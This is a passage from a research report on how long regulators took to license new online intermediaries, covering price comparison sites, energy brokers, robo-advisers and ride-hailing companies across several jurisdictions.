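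### The EU names comparison sites

The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive, adopted in January 2016, removed the ambiguity. Its new definition of insurance distribution expressly includes giving information about policies according to criteria the customer selects online, and ranking policies or comparing their prices, if the customer can then buy a policy directly or indirectly through the site. The preamble excludes sites run by public authorities or consumer associations that only compare products and do not aim to conclude a contract.

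The 2016 directive, the first law to name comparison sites, applied from October 2018, about 16 years after Confused.com opened. That lag is more than five times as long as the lag to the UK licence duty. The change was modest for UK sites because the FSA had already treated them as intermediaries. In a country that had read the 2002 directive more narrowly, the 2016 definition could create a duty where none had been recognised.

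### One website, several sets of rules

A single website may compare both car insurance and electricity. The CMA studied comparison tools from September 2016 to September 2017. Halfway through, it described their regulation as an inconsistent patchwork, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2017). It considered whether the differences distorted competition and whether to introduce principles for all sectors.

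The final report was mostly favourable about customers' experience. The CMA set out principles for sites to be clear, accurate, responsible and easy to use. According to Inside Global Tech's *Price comparison websites* (2017), it was also concerned about exclusive or preferential deals, the use of personal data, and how openly sites described their arrangements with suppliers. The concern about deals led to enforcement under competition law, which applies whether or not a firm needs a licence. In 2020 the CMA fined the owner of ComparetheMarket £17.9 million over contracts that stopped home insurers from offering lower prices on rival sites. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2022.

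Credit had no comparable gap, because the Consumer Credit Act 1974 had made introducing borrowers to lenders a licensed activity, called credit brokerage, before comparison sites existed. A site that compared loans or credit cards for commission therefore needed a licence even if it only introduced customers. In April 2014 responsibility for consumer credit passed from the Office of Fair Trading to the FCA, which supervised firms more strictly and required existing licence holders to move to FCA authorisation.

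Energy comparison sites have gone unlicensed for far longer. uSwitch began comparing household energy tariffs in 2000, and sites in Britain still do not need a licence to do so. The energy regulator, Ofgem, oversees a voluntary set of standards called the Confidence Code. Sites do not have to join a dispute scheme, so households with a complaint may not have access to an ombudsman.

The delay arose because Ofgem's powers cover only activities listed in statute, and adding one takes an Act of Parliament. According to the UK government's *Regulating third-party intermediaries (TPIs) in the retail energy market* (2025), this limited Ofgem to indirect or voluntary measures "for more than a decade", although it knew of harm to consumers. The government called for evidence in 2021 and consulted on regulation in late 2024. In October 2025 it announced that Ofgem would regulate energy intermediaries.

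Most of the pressure for the change came from the conduct of brokers selling to small businesses and charities. These brokers had charged hidden commissions and in some cases posed as suppliers. The UK government thought harm to households was rarer and less costly, partly because most households use large comparison sites that follow the Confidence Code or are regulated by the FCA for other products. Comparison sites will probably come under the energy rules because of what energy brokers did, much as they came under the insurance rules in 2005 because the EU was regulating insurance brokers.

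Under the government's plan, any business that helps arrange energy supply contracts for consumers would have to register with Ofgem, and its senior people would have to pass a "fit and proper" test. This includes auto-switchers, which move customers to new tariffs on their behalf. The government dropped its proposal for a separate AI category and would instead regulate whatever activity the AI performs, so the rules would also cover AI agents that take over the work of comparison sites. Parliament could later add connected activities without a new Act. Existing firms would have a transition period to register.

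None of this is yet law. Ofgem has published good practice principles, but it cannot enforce them. Van Rensburg's Ofgem blog post, *Third-party intermediaries*, said that the regulator would propose its first ideas for rules the year after completing its market review. The call for evidence for that review, *Third-party intermediaries (TPIs) market review*, closed in July 2026. The government introduced the Energy Independence Bill, which contains the new powers, on 4 November 2026 (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands*, 2026). The bill reached its second reading, its first full Commons debate, in early December. The energy case is therefore censored at about 26 years.

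### Google Compare

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Anyone who sells, solicits or negotiates it in a state needs that state's producer licence ("producer" covers both agents and brokers). The requirement depends on the activity, so it applies online as it does in an office.

Google opened Google Compare, a car insurance comparison service, to Californian drivers in March 2015, having run a similar service in the UK since 2012. Before the American launch, a Google subsidiary obtained producer licences in about half the states. Insurers paid Google when a customer bought a policy. Google closed the service in both countries in March 2016, telling its partners that the service had not done as well as hoped.

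There was no regulatory lag, and Google accepted the licences without arguing that it was only a search engine. Its resources make it an unusual example, since a start-up would find it much harder to apply to dozens of states before earning anything. Square, another American company that needed state licences, had started without them.

### Dates by sector

Each delay runs from the launch of the service named in the row. The delays are approximate where only the year of launch is certain.

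| Sector and starting point | Official position | Rule adopted | Licence duty | First licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK insurance: Confused.com, 2002 | May 2008, by implication (6 years); June 2011, with reasons, in draft (9 years) | 2003 (1 year) | January 2005 (2 to 3 years) | By May 2008 (at most 6 years) |
| UK credit: first comparison sites, about 2000 | Existing statute | 1974 (before launch) | From launch (zero); FCA authorisation from April 2014 | Under the older credit regime |
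| UK energy: uSwitch, 2000 | By September 2024 (24 years) | None by December 2026; bill before Parliament | None by December 2026 (at least 26 years) | None |
| US states, insurance: Google Compare, March 2015 | Existing state laws | Before launch | March 2015 (zero) | Before launch |

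## Robo-advisers, from 2010

The first American robo-advisers registered as investment advisers under a 1940 statute before they took on customers, much as Google obtained its American licences before it sold a policy. The licensing duty therefore applied to them from the start. Regulators then took six to eight years to explain how software could meet duties written with human advisers in mind.

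### Questionnaire, portfolio, rebalancing

A new customer fills in an online questionnaire about income, savings, goals, tolerance for losses and when they will need the money. The software uses the answers to choose a portfolio, often from a short list the firm has designed in advance. Many firms build these portfolios from exchange-traded funds, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains. Someone saving for a distant retirement might get mostly shares, and someone buying a house in three years might get mostly bonds. The customer usually also gives the firm permission to trade in the account without asking each time, which is called discretion. When market movements push the mix away from its target, the software rebalances the portfolio by selling some of what has risen and buying what has fallen.

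Some firms add tax-loss harvesting. The software sells a fund that has fallen below its purchase price, so that the customer can set the loss against taxable gains, and buys a similar fund to keep the portfolio much as it was. US tax law disallows the loss if the customer buys a substantially identical security within 30 days of the sale, a transaction known as a wash sale. Most of the money at stake in the later enforcement cases involved tax-loss harvesting.

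This section dates robo-advisers from the launch of Betterment in 2010, the year given in its founder's interview in CFA Institute's *Full Auto*. Its rival Wealthfront opened a year earlier under the name kaChing, but in 2010 it was giving small investors access to human fund managers (Chapman, 2010, *Wealthfront lets regular folks invest like the rich*). It moved to software-run portfolios later.

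### Why the firms registered from the start

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay, whether a person or a program chooses the investments. The Act excludes publishers of genuine financial publications, and in 1985 the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to newsletters that give every reader the same advice. A robo-adviser can't easily claim the exclusion, because it tailors its advice to each customer's answers and then trades in the customer's account.

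A robo-adviser that dealt directly with the public had no licensed adviser behind it. Its whole service was advice, so if it had claimed to supply only technology, nobody would have been responsible for that advice. PayPal, by contrast, could say that banks moved the money, and comparison sites could say that insurers sold the policies.

Registration was also easier to get than the licences PayPal needed. An adviser files a form describing its business, and the SEC must grant the registration within 45 days or begin proceedings to deny it. The SEC sets no general minimum capital and does not assess the quality of the advice before registering an adviser. Betterment has been registered since 2009 and Wealthfront since 2008, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) and *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018).

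A start-up would not normally have qualified for federal registration, because in 1996 Congress left most advisers managing less than $25 million to the states and barred them from registering with the SEC. An online adviser could gain customers in any state at any time, so it might have had to register in one state after another. In December 2002 the SEC created the "internet adviser exemption" to solve this problem. The exemption lifts the ban on small online advisers registering federally, but they must still register. Federal registration replaces most state licensing. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Investment Advisers Operating Through the Internet* (2024) gives this history.

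The 2002 rule already treated people who gave advice through a website as investment advisers, so the official position came seven to eight years before Betterment opened. Some firms were already advising online in 2002, which suggests an earlier emergence date. Using that date would not change the result, because the 1940 Act applied to those firms too.

### What the licence had not settled

A registered adviser is a fiduciary, so it must act in the client's best interests, disclose its conflicts of interest, and give only advice that suits the client's finances and goals. Human advisers learn about a client largely by talking to them. In April 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division took the position that fully automated advisers, as then structured, might be inherently unable to meet a state-registered adviser's fiduciary duties. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017)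 reprints the policy statement, which did not govern firms registered with the SEC, such as Betterment. The statement shows that officials can doubt a business's ability to comply with rules that clearly cover it.

Regulators elsewhere also had to explain how existing licences applied. The table counts from Betterment's launch, although local firms often started later.

| Jurisdiction | Existing regime | Guidance on automated advice | Time from 2010 launch |
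|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Financial services licence | August 2016 | About 6 years |
| United States | Registration as an investment adviser | February 2017 | About 7 years |
| European Union | Authorisation as an investment firm | May 2018 | About 8 years |
| Singapore | Fund management or financial adviser's licence | October 2018 | About 8 years |

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) considered the law "technology neutral", so a digital adviser needed a licence, or had to act under someone else's, from its first day. ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016) used invented businesses to show which services need a licence. A website that lists the features of financial products without rating them does not. An app that recommends a few model portfolios without asking about the customer gives general advice and needs a licence.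 An app that matches the portfolio to the customer's answers gives personal advice, which carries heavier duties. A company that only builds the algorithm for a licensed firm needs no licence, and the licensed firm remains responsible for the advice.

ASIC also had to fill a gap in Australia's training and competence standards, which applied to people who gave advice. Because a robo-adviser gave advice without a person, a firm could have held a licence without employing anyone who met the standards. ASIC required at least one responsible manager to meet them, and gave firms six months to comply. It also expected each firm to review the advice regularly and to have someone who understood the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithm, though not necessarily the code.

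The SEC (2017) published its staff's guidance on 23 February 2017. The staff had seen firms base their advice mainly or solely on an online questionnaire, sometimes asking only about age, income and financial goals. Often the customer could not add context, and no employee could ask a follow-up question. The staff suggested that firms consider whether the answers gave enough information to judge what was suitable, whether the questions were clear, and what happened when answers conflicted. For example, if a customer reported a low tolerance for losses but wanted the highest returns, the software could alert the customer or flag the answers for an employee to check. The staff did not forbid reliance on questionnaires or set a minimum number of questions.

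Many firms let customers reject the recommended portfolio and pick another. The staff suggested that these firms explain, perhaps in a pop-up box, why they thought a different portfolio better fitted the customer's stated goals. The staff also suggested that firms test their code before and after putting it into use, tell customers about changes that could materially affect their portfolios, and explain when they might override the algorithm.

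Some robo-advisers might still have had to register as investment funds under a separate law, the Investment Company Act of 1940, because a programme that manages many small accounts in much the same way can resemble a fund. An SEC rule exempts programmes that treat clients individually, and SEC staff invited firms with unusual designs to ask for advice.

Lawyers at Morgan Lewis welcomed the guidance. In *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers*, Stone emphasised that SEC staff had recognised robo-advisers as fiduciaries and suggested how they could meet the Act's requirements. That answered the doubt raised in Massachusetts, although staff guidance does not bind the SEC or the courts.

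The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) had guidelines from 2012 on suitability, the duty to match investments to the client. The updated version, ESMA (2018), applied to investment advice and portfolio management under the EU's revised investment services law. According to A&O Shearman's *European Securities and Markets Authority Issues Final Guidelines on MiFID II Suitability* (2018), it largely confirmed the older text and extended it to automated advice. It added that firms should tell customers if a questionnaire might be the sole basis for the advice. Finance Magnates' *ESMA Updates Portfolio Management and Robo-Advisor Guidelines* described the guidelines as a strong recommendation rather than an absolute obligation.

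In Singapore, by contrast, the existing licence was hard for newcomers to get. Firms wishing to manage funds for retail investors had to show a track record, which a start-up could not have. In *Facilitating The Provision Of Digital Advisory Services* (2017), the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) noted that firms it already regulated could offer digital advice, and some had begun. It proposed no separate licence for robo-advisers, but would let them serve retail investors without the track record if they met safeguards, such as offering diversified portfolios of simple assets (The Nation, *Path clear for robo advisers in financial services*). MAS adopted the change in its October 2018 guidelines. It also allowed exemptions from some duties to collect information about clients (Pinsent Masons, *Singapore eases robo-advice eligibility regulations*).

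### The first enforcement cases

The SEC (2018) brought its first cases against robo-advisers on 21 December 2018, about eight years after Betterment's launch. Neither case concerned a missing licence. Wealthfront had falsely told customers for more than three years that it monitored all their accounts for transactions that might trigger wash sales. At least 31 per cent of the accounts using its tax-loss harvesting had some wash sales, but these made up only about 2.3 per cent of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. Wealthfront had also paid bloggers for referrals without the required disclosures. Its penalty was $250,000.

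Hedgeable, a much smaller firm, paid an $80,000 penalty for misleading advertising. It had compared its clients' returns with those of two competitors, but included less than 4 per cent of its own accounts, and those had done better than average. A human adviser could have broken the same rules.

The SEC's April 2023 case against Betterment was more about the software. In January 2016 Betterment began scanning accounts for tax losses every other trading day instead of daily, because of limits on its trading volume. Some of its marketing still promised daily scans until 2019. Two coding errors also switched scanning off, in some cases for nearly three years, in about 760 accounts whose owners had turned it on. In total, customers lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts. Without admitting or denying the findings, Betterment paid $9 million, which the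 SEC directed to affected customers.

The Betterment order went further than the 2017 guidance. The SEC faulted Betterment for lacking procedures to make engineers and compliance staff communicate, so that disclosures would be updated when the code changed. It also treated a customer's choice to switch on tax-loss harvesting as a written agreement that the firm had to keep on record, and Betterment could not show which customers had enabled the feature at certain times. Both points apply an old duty to a situation the 1940 Act's drafters could not have foreseen.

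### Two proposals from one meeting

At a meeting on 26 July 2023, the SEC proposed two rules for automated advice (Powell 2023, *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*). It adopted the narrower rule eight months later and withdrew the broader one after almost two years.

The narrower rule tightened the internet adviser exemption. The number of firms registered solely through the exemption had grown from about 107 at the end of 2015 to 261 in June 2023. SEC examiners found that nearly half of the examined firms that claimed the exemption did not qualify. Some had no interactive website, and others employed people who gave advice outside it. Their federal registration still kept state regulators from licensing them.

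The amended rule requires a firm to have a working interactive website at all times and to advise more than one client through it. Firms can no longer advise up to 14 clients by other means. The SEC received eight comments, mostly supportive, and adopted the rule on 27 March 2024. Firms had to comply by 31 March 2025, and those that no longer qualified had until 29 June to move to state registration (SEC, 2024). The rule changed which regulator supervised some small firms, but they still had to register. Large firms such as Betterment, which reported $33.8 billion under management in 2022, qualify for federal registration because of their size.

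The broader proposal covered brokers as well as advisers. According to the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, it grew partly out of the SEC staff's report on the 2021 surge in GameStop shares, which small investors had traded heavily through phone apps. The concern was that software could learn to steer customers towards whatever earned the firm most. The SEC (2023) said firms would have to take steps to stop such technology from placing their interests ahead of investors'. An adviser can often deal with a conflict by disclosing it fully and obtaining the client's informed consent, but the proposal would have required firms to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

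The commissioners voted 3–2 to publish the proposal, which Free Writings (2025) calls "extremely controversial". On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew it along with 13 others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that any future action would need a new proposal. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* notes that most observers had already doubted that the new commissioners would adopt them.

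Robo-advisers still owed a fiduciary duty after the withdrawal. But about 15 years had passed by then without a dedicated rule on these conflicts, so a study measuring the time to such a rule would have to treat robo-advisers as a censored case. The duty to hold a licence applied from the start, so the lag on that measure is zero.

### Does a zero-lag case belong in the set?

Robo-advisers do not count under the strict definition of reclassification, because Betterment and Wealthfront never claimed to be outside the regime and the SEC had nothing to overturn. Including them would also make it hard to exclude Google Compare and many online banks and brokers. If all of them counted, the typical delay could fall to zero without any regulator having acted faster in a disputed case. PayPal is different because it had to argue with regulators about what kind of business it was, even though its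 lag was also zero where a state's existing law applied.

The case for including robo-advisers is that a forecaster often doesn't know in advance whether a new business will dispute its status. Some new intermediaries need a licence from the start, and leaving them out makes regulators look slower than they are, just as leaving out censored cases makes them look faster. The sample probably also leans towards disputes, because they produce court judgments and news stories, while an uncontested registration leaves little record beyond a form.

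The strict definition suits a study of how long officials take to reject a firm's claim to be unregulated. The wider set is better for forecasting if the zero is reported separately, since one zero among five cases can lower the average considerably. The zero is most informative about businesses whose whole service fits an old legal definition. An AI system paid to recommend particular investments to individual customers may fit one, but an agent that compares, orders and pays in one sequence doesn't obviously fit any.

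Firms may also have spent time waiting for permission even where the measured lag is zero. Singapore's track-record requirement could keep a new robo-adviser from serving retail investors until MAS relaxed it in 2018. In Branwen's terms this is regulatory delay, and a lag measured from the opening of the first service does not include it.

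## Ride-hailing companies, from 2010

Ride-hailing companies usually started carrying passengers first and argued about licences afterwards, whereas robo-advisers registered before they took on customers. A ride-hailing company runs a phone app that matches a passenger with a nearby driver, sets the fare, charges the passenger's card and pays the driver after taking a share. Uber, the best-known example, opened in San Francisco in mid-2010 as UberCab, and by October two public bodies had ordered it to stop. Almost every US state later passed its own law on ride-hailing, so there are far more decisions with known dates for ride-hailing than for payments, price comparison or robo-advice.

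### What the technology claim was worth

Uber described itself as a technology company that connected passengers with independent drivers. This description mattered a great deal because a company that only wrote software was not subject to the rules for taxis and limousines. Taxis were among the most tightly licensed local trades, and many American cities capped the number of cabs, fixed fares, inspected cars and vetted drivers. Limousine firms generally escaped the caps and fixed fares, but they needed a permit and commercial insurance and could carry only passengers who had booked in advance.

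The practical worry was insurance, because personal car policies often exclude driving for hire. *Transportation Network Companies* (Goodin and Moran, 2017), evidence that two Texas A&M researchers gave to a state senate committee, reports that the companies at first relied mainly on drivers' own policies while drivers had the app open but had not accepted a ride. A pedestrian hit during that time might have found no insurer willing to pay. In 2015 Uber, Lyft and a group of insurers agreed on a model bill for state legislatures. It required $1 million of cover once a driver accepted a ride, and lower minimums while the driver waited for one.

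Courts and regulators mostly rejected ride-hailing companies' claim to be technology companies. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery et al., 2018) quotes the federal judge Edward Chen, who thought Uber no more a technology company than Yellow Cab, which dispatched its taxis by radio. His comparison rebuts the idea that using software exempts a firm from transport law, but it does not establish which transport licence the firm needs.

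### California invents a category

The October 2010 orders came from San Francisco's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines. A petition from the time, mikerowan's *Let UberCab be Uber*, urged people to defend the company. UberCab dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. At the time it used professional drivers in black cars, so the dispute was about whether the firm that took the booking needed its own permit.

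Regulators faced a harder case in 2012, when Lyft, SideCar and Uber's cheaper service, UberX, began offering rides from ordinary people driving their own cars. That November the CPUC announced fines of $20,000 each for Lyft, SideCar and Uber for operating illegally (CPUC 2012). In December it opened a rulemaking on the whole trade, and early in 2013 its enforcement staff signed settlements that let all three companies keep operating while it was under way. The companies therefore spent most of the proceeding building the market that the CPUC was deciding how to regulate.

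Uber argued that it was not a carrier and that a recent state law barred the CPUC from regulating internet-based services. SideCar said it was a platform for ridesharing, which the law exempted, and both SideCar and Lyft described passengers' payments as voluntary. Taxi and limousine firms wanted the existing rules to apply to the newcomers. The CPUC responded with its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), adopted on 19 September.

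The CPUC reasoned that it was regulating the ride, not the app, and that Uber did essentially the same job as a limousine firm's dispatch office. Uber had compared itself to Google, which did not become an energy utility by offering PowerMeter, a program that showed households their electricity use. The CPUC replied that Google took no money from those households, while Uber collected the fare, kept a share and passed on the rest. It conceded that the comparison might have fit better if Uber had only shown a map of available cars, without handling bookings or taking a share of the fare.

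Voluntary payment did not help Lyft and SideCar either. In a 1965 case about a skating rink owner who wanted to drive customers to the rink, the CPUC had decided that even a free ride counts as paid transport if the business benefits from it. The remaining question was whether app rides were "prearranged", as limousine rides must be, or closer to hailing a taxi. Washington State required at least 15 minutes between booking and pick-up, and an international association of transport regulators had proposed 30. The CPUC set no minimum and treated a ride as prearranged if the passenger had installed the app and entered a location, even if the car came almost at once. Under a 30-minute rule, UberX could hardly have operated legally.

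So the companies were carriers under existing law. The CPUC nevertheless created a new kind of carrier for them, the transportation network company (TNC), which uses an online platform to connect passengers with drivers who use their personal vehicles. A TNC may not own the cars. The company, and not each driver, needs the permit. It must also:

- insure each incident for at least $1 million while drivers are providing the service;
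- check drivers' criminal and driving records, and train them;
- put each car through a 19-point inspection every year;
- refuse street hails, and stay away from airports that have not authorised it;
- report every year on refused rides, accidents and requests for wheelchair-accessible cars;
- pay the CPUC a third of one per cent of its Californian revenue.

UberX had to apply for a TNC permit, and existing TNCs had until about early January 2014 to do so. Uber's black-car service did not fit the definition of a TNC, so the CPUC left its status to a second phase and demanded proof of insurance within 30 days. In July, Uber had welcomed the draft decision in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) because it created a long-term framework for personal-car services and left the black-car business alone.

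The CPUC read its existing powers as requiring the companies to have permission from their first ride. On that reading the licensing lag was zero, as it was for PayPal in states whose money-transmitter laws applied. Measured to the new permit, the lag was a little over three years from Uber's launch, or just over one year from the first personal-car services. The date of the new permit is the better guide to when the state gained control, though that control was partial. In January 2016 the CPUC's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) penalised Uber's subsidiary for failing to comply with the 2013 decision, chiefly by withholding required data. Uber paid a $7.6 million fine and kept its permit.

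### From Colorado to 49 states

In June 2014 Colorado became the first state to pass a statute on transportation network companies (TNCs). The other states followed quickly. The table leaves out the District of Columbia, which had passed a law by May 2016.

| Date | States with a statewide TNC rule | States without | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1 | 49 | CPUC decision |
| June 2014 | 2 | 48 | Colorado's statute added |
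| December 2015 | More than 25 | Fewer than 25 | Rosebrook |
| May 2016 | 33 | 17 | Goodin and Moran |
| 1 March 2017 | 43 | 7 | Goodin and Moran |
| June 2017 | 48 | 2 | Texas A&M Transportation Institute |
| End of 2018 | 49 | 1 (Oregon) | Rosebrook |

The 2017 figures come from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's running tracker, *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*, and testimony based on it. The other series comes from *Uber Politics* (Rosebrook, 2019), a doctoral dissertation that compiles every state policy on ride-hailing and short-term rentals from 2009 to 2018. The two sources differ on how many states still had no law in mid-2017. The tracker showed two, while Rosebrook counted eight at 36 months after the first law, which would be mid-2017 if that law was Colorado's. They may have coded partial laws differently or treated different laws as the first. The tracker's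 snapshots are easier to use because they are dated, so a reader does not have to guess the starting point.

Some statewide rules did not require ride-hailing companies to hold a permit. Goodin and Moran examined 35 jurisdictions in May 2016: the 33 states, the District of Columbia, and Delaware, which had only a memorandum of understanding with Uber. All 35 addressed insurance, but only 24 required a permit. Six of the 43 states in the March 2017 count regulated only insurance. Any survival estimate based on these counts must therefore specify whether it measures the time to any statewide rule or the time to a permit requirement, which fewer states adopted.

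The permits varied just as much. Montana charged $500 a year and Colorado $111,250. Nevada adopted 24 of the 31 policies that Goodin and Moran looked for, and Washington State adopted three. Many of the common requirements, such as electronic receipts and a ban on street hails, matched what the apps already did, so the companies had to change little to comply.

Most of these laws also took power away from cities, which had traditionally regulated taxis. Austin, for example, required fingerprint checks on drivers, and Uber and Lyft suspended service there after voters upheld the rule in May 2016. A year later the Texas legislature passed a law that cancelled every Texas city's TNC rules, and the companies came back. By early 2018, Borkholder and colleagues counted 41 states that had limited local control in some way.

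### What the lobbying studies found

Researchers have studied how quickly these laws spread because the companies wanted them. Borkholder and colleagues, writing for two organisations that campaign for workers' rights, studied six states where the companies were very active. They read lobbying records and emails between officials and companies, and spoke with more than 30 people. They found 370 Uber lobbyists registered across 44 states in 2016, and draft legislation in Oregon and Ohio that Uber had written or co-written. Their account is detailed, but they chose states where the companies were active, so it can't show how often the tactics failed. They failed in Oregon, which still had no statewide law at the end of 2018, and in Washington. The industry's bills in Washington stalled from 2015, apart from insurance rules, according to a summary report for the Washington State Legislature,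 and the state did not adopt comprehensive regulation until 2022.

In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) follow Uber through city councils, state legislatures and courts. They describe how the newcomer ignores the existing rules and then helps shape a separate regime, leaving taxis under the old one. They call the result "challenger capture", adapting the older idea that established firms capture their regulators. Uber spoke for its customers and drivers in these fights, but the drivers gained less from the arrangement.

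Cities were less hostile than the companies' complaints suggest. *Uber Über Regulation?* found that 77.5 per cent of the 40 largest American cities approved the companies, although established interest groups somewhat limited acceptance. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) counts 130 local bans in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019. The two findings are compatible if cities banned the service and later approved it.

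Wen and colleagues also tested whether the companies' in-app messages asking customers to contact lawmakers influenced state laws from 2012 to 2019. Because companies may campaign hardest where they expect trouble, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor meant to affect the amount of campaigning without affecting the law directly. Campaigns were associated with both a higher chance of legalisation and stricter rules to protect users, whereas ordinary lobbying was not associated with both. The link to stricter rules appeared only where users could write their own messages, which suggests that some users asked for things the companies had not intended.

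Rosebrook gives the companies less of the credit. By the end of 2018, 49 states had legislated on ride-hailing but only 22 on short-term rentals such as Airbnb's, although both businesses were new, popular and well funded. She found little statistical evidence that party politics drove the difference. Her case studies suggest that it came from what each level of government already regulated. States regulate insurance, and the ride-hailing bills reached them as insurance bills with text already written. They mostly left rentals to cities, which regulate land use. This explanation is plausible but untested, because there are only two industries to compare.

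Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, measured the time from the first local launch, which was often illegal, to state legalisation. States with greater regulatory freedom legalised sooner. A short lag in this data can therefore mean that a state was quick to permit a business rather than to restrain it.

### London, Luxembourg and Asia

Uber faced very different laws outside the United States. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) compares the American, German and Swedish responses, which ranged from accommodation to outright bans. The disputes centred on different issues in each country, and so drew in different groups.

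London could license Uber under an existing law, the Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998, which required a licence for anyone taking bookings for minicabs (cars that may not pick up passengers on the street). Transport for London (TfL) licensed Uber's local company in May 2012, shortly before the service opened, so there was no lag. Taxi drivers argued that the app worked as a taximeter, which minicabs may not have, but the High Court disagreed in October 2015. In September 2017 TfL refused to renew the licence because it did not consider Uber "fit and proper", citing among other things how the company reported serious crimes. A magistrate granted a 15-month licence in 2018. TfL refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and made at least 14,000 trips, and a court again restored the licence in 2020. Uber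 kept trading throughout its appeals, but it changed its management and procedures to win them. California had similar leverage only after it created a permit that it could threaten to take away.

A Barcelona taxi association sued Uber over UberPop, a service using unlicensed drivers, and the Spanish judge asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Uber supplied transport or an "information society service". Under EU law, the latter does not need prior authorisation merely for being online. On 20 December 2017 the Court ruled that Uber's service was "inherently linked to a transport service". The Court reasoned that without the app, the amateur drivers would not have offered rides and the passengers would not have found them. Uber also had decisive influence over the terms, since it set the maximum fare, collected the money and could exclude drivers.

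The ruling left each member state free to require a licence but did not create one. Its immediate effect was modest because Uber had by then largely moved to licensed drivers in Europe. Three years later the same Court again based its decision on how much control the company had over the deal, not on its use of an app. It classified Romania's Star Taxi App as an information society service because the app only passed requests to taxi drivers who already had licences, and did not set or collect fares.

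China issued national rules in July 2016, effective that November. Platforms, drivers and cars each needed a permit, and cities could add conditions. Beijing and Shanghai restricted driving to local residents with locally registered cars. The rules took effect four years and two months after Didi launched its taxi-hailing app in September 2012, and two years and three months after it launched its private-car service in August 2014. The transport ministry had banned private cars from the platforms in January 2015, while saying it favoured innovation, but many operated on them anyway.

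Uber arrived in Singapore in early 2013. An act of May 2015, in force from that September, required apps that booked taxis to register with the transport authority, but it did not cover private-hire cars, which were then becoming the larger part of the business. The Point-to-Point Passenger Transport Industry Act of August 2019 brought both under one system and required ride-hailing operators to hold a licence from October 2020. Uber had left by then, having sold its regional business to Grab in 2018. Singapore therefore took more than seven years to license the main business, although counting only to the 2015 act would give a lag of under three years.

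Hong Kong legislated even later. Uber opened there in mid-2014, and police began arresting drivers in 2015 for carrying passengers without a hire-car permit. The courts upheld convictions, but the service continued. The legislature passed a licensing law for platforms in October 2025, more than 11 years after the launch, and left important details, including the number of cars, to later rules.

### The company's licence and the driver's status

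Whether a ride-hailing company needs a transport licence is a separate question from whether its drivers are self-employed. Licensing protects passengers and the public, and a transport regulator usually decides whether it is required. Employment status affects drivers' wages and holidays, and disputes about it usually reach a labour court. Lawyers use similar facts in both kinds of case, such as who sets the fare, so it is easy to confuse the dates of the decisions.

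Two UK drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, won a case against Uber at an employment tribunal in 2016 and at the Supreme Court on 19 February 2021. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the drivers were "workers", a category between employee and self-employed that carries the minimum wage and paid holiday. Uber set the fares and contract terms, penalised drivers who turned down too many rides, managed them through passenger ratings and limited their contact with passengers. The court counted drivers as working whenever they were logged in, within their licensed area and willing to accept a trip. Uber's operator had held a TfL licence for most of the nine years before the judgment, so treating the judgment as the end of the licensing lag would lengthen the lag from zero to almost nine years.

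The judgment did, however, affect licensing. The Supreme Court doubted that the 1998 Act allowed Uber to act only as a booking agent, and in December 2021 the High Court confirmed that a London operator must itself contract with the passenger to provide the ride.

American legislatures often settled licensing and drivers' employment status in one bill. OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation* counts 32 states whose ride-hailing laws deal with employment status. Indiana and Ohio declared that drivers are not employees, while North Carolina presumed that they are contractors but let a driver prove otherwise. California licensed the companies in 2013 without deciding drivers' status, then passed a law in 2019 that would have made many drivers employees. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 22, which the companies had funded and which kept drivers as contractors with some guaranteed benefits.

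### Dates by jurisdiction

As in the earlier tables, each delay runs from the launch named in the row.

| Jurisdiction and starting point | Official position | Rule adopted | Licence duty | First licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: Uber, mid-2010 | October 2010 (under 6 months) | September 2013 (3 years) | From launch under existing law (zero); new permit from September 2013 (3 years) | 2014 (about 4 years) |
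| London: Uber, mid-2012 | May 2012, by granting the licence (before launch) | 1998 (before launch) | From launch (zero) | May 2012 (before launch) |
| EU: Uber in Paris, December 2011 | December 2017 (6 years) | None at EU level | Varies by country | Varies by country |
| China: Didi, September 2012 | January 2015, on private cars (2 years 4 months) | July 2016 (3 years 10 months) | November 2016 (4 years 2 months) | Early 2017 (about 4½ years) |
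| Singapore: Uber, early 2013 | November 2014, on taxi apps (nearly 2 years) | May 2015 for taxi apps (over 2 years); August 2019 for all ride-hailing (6½ years) | September 2015 for taxi apps (2½ years); October 2020 for all ride-hailing (7 to 8 years) | October 2020, for ride-hailing (7 to 8 years) |
| Hong Kong: Uber, mid-2014 | 2015, by arrests (about 1 year) | October 2025 (over 11 years) | After October 2025 (over 11 years) | Not before 2026 |

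## Crypto exchanges, from 2010

Crypto exchanges opened in the same year as Uber and Betterment, but most governments took much longer to license them. These exchanges are online businesses where customers buy and sell cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin, digital money that no government or bank issues. Governments usually made exchanges register for anti-money-laundering checks first. A full licence, with rules on how to treat customers, came years later or has yet to come.

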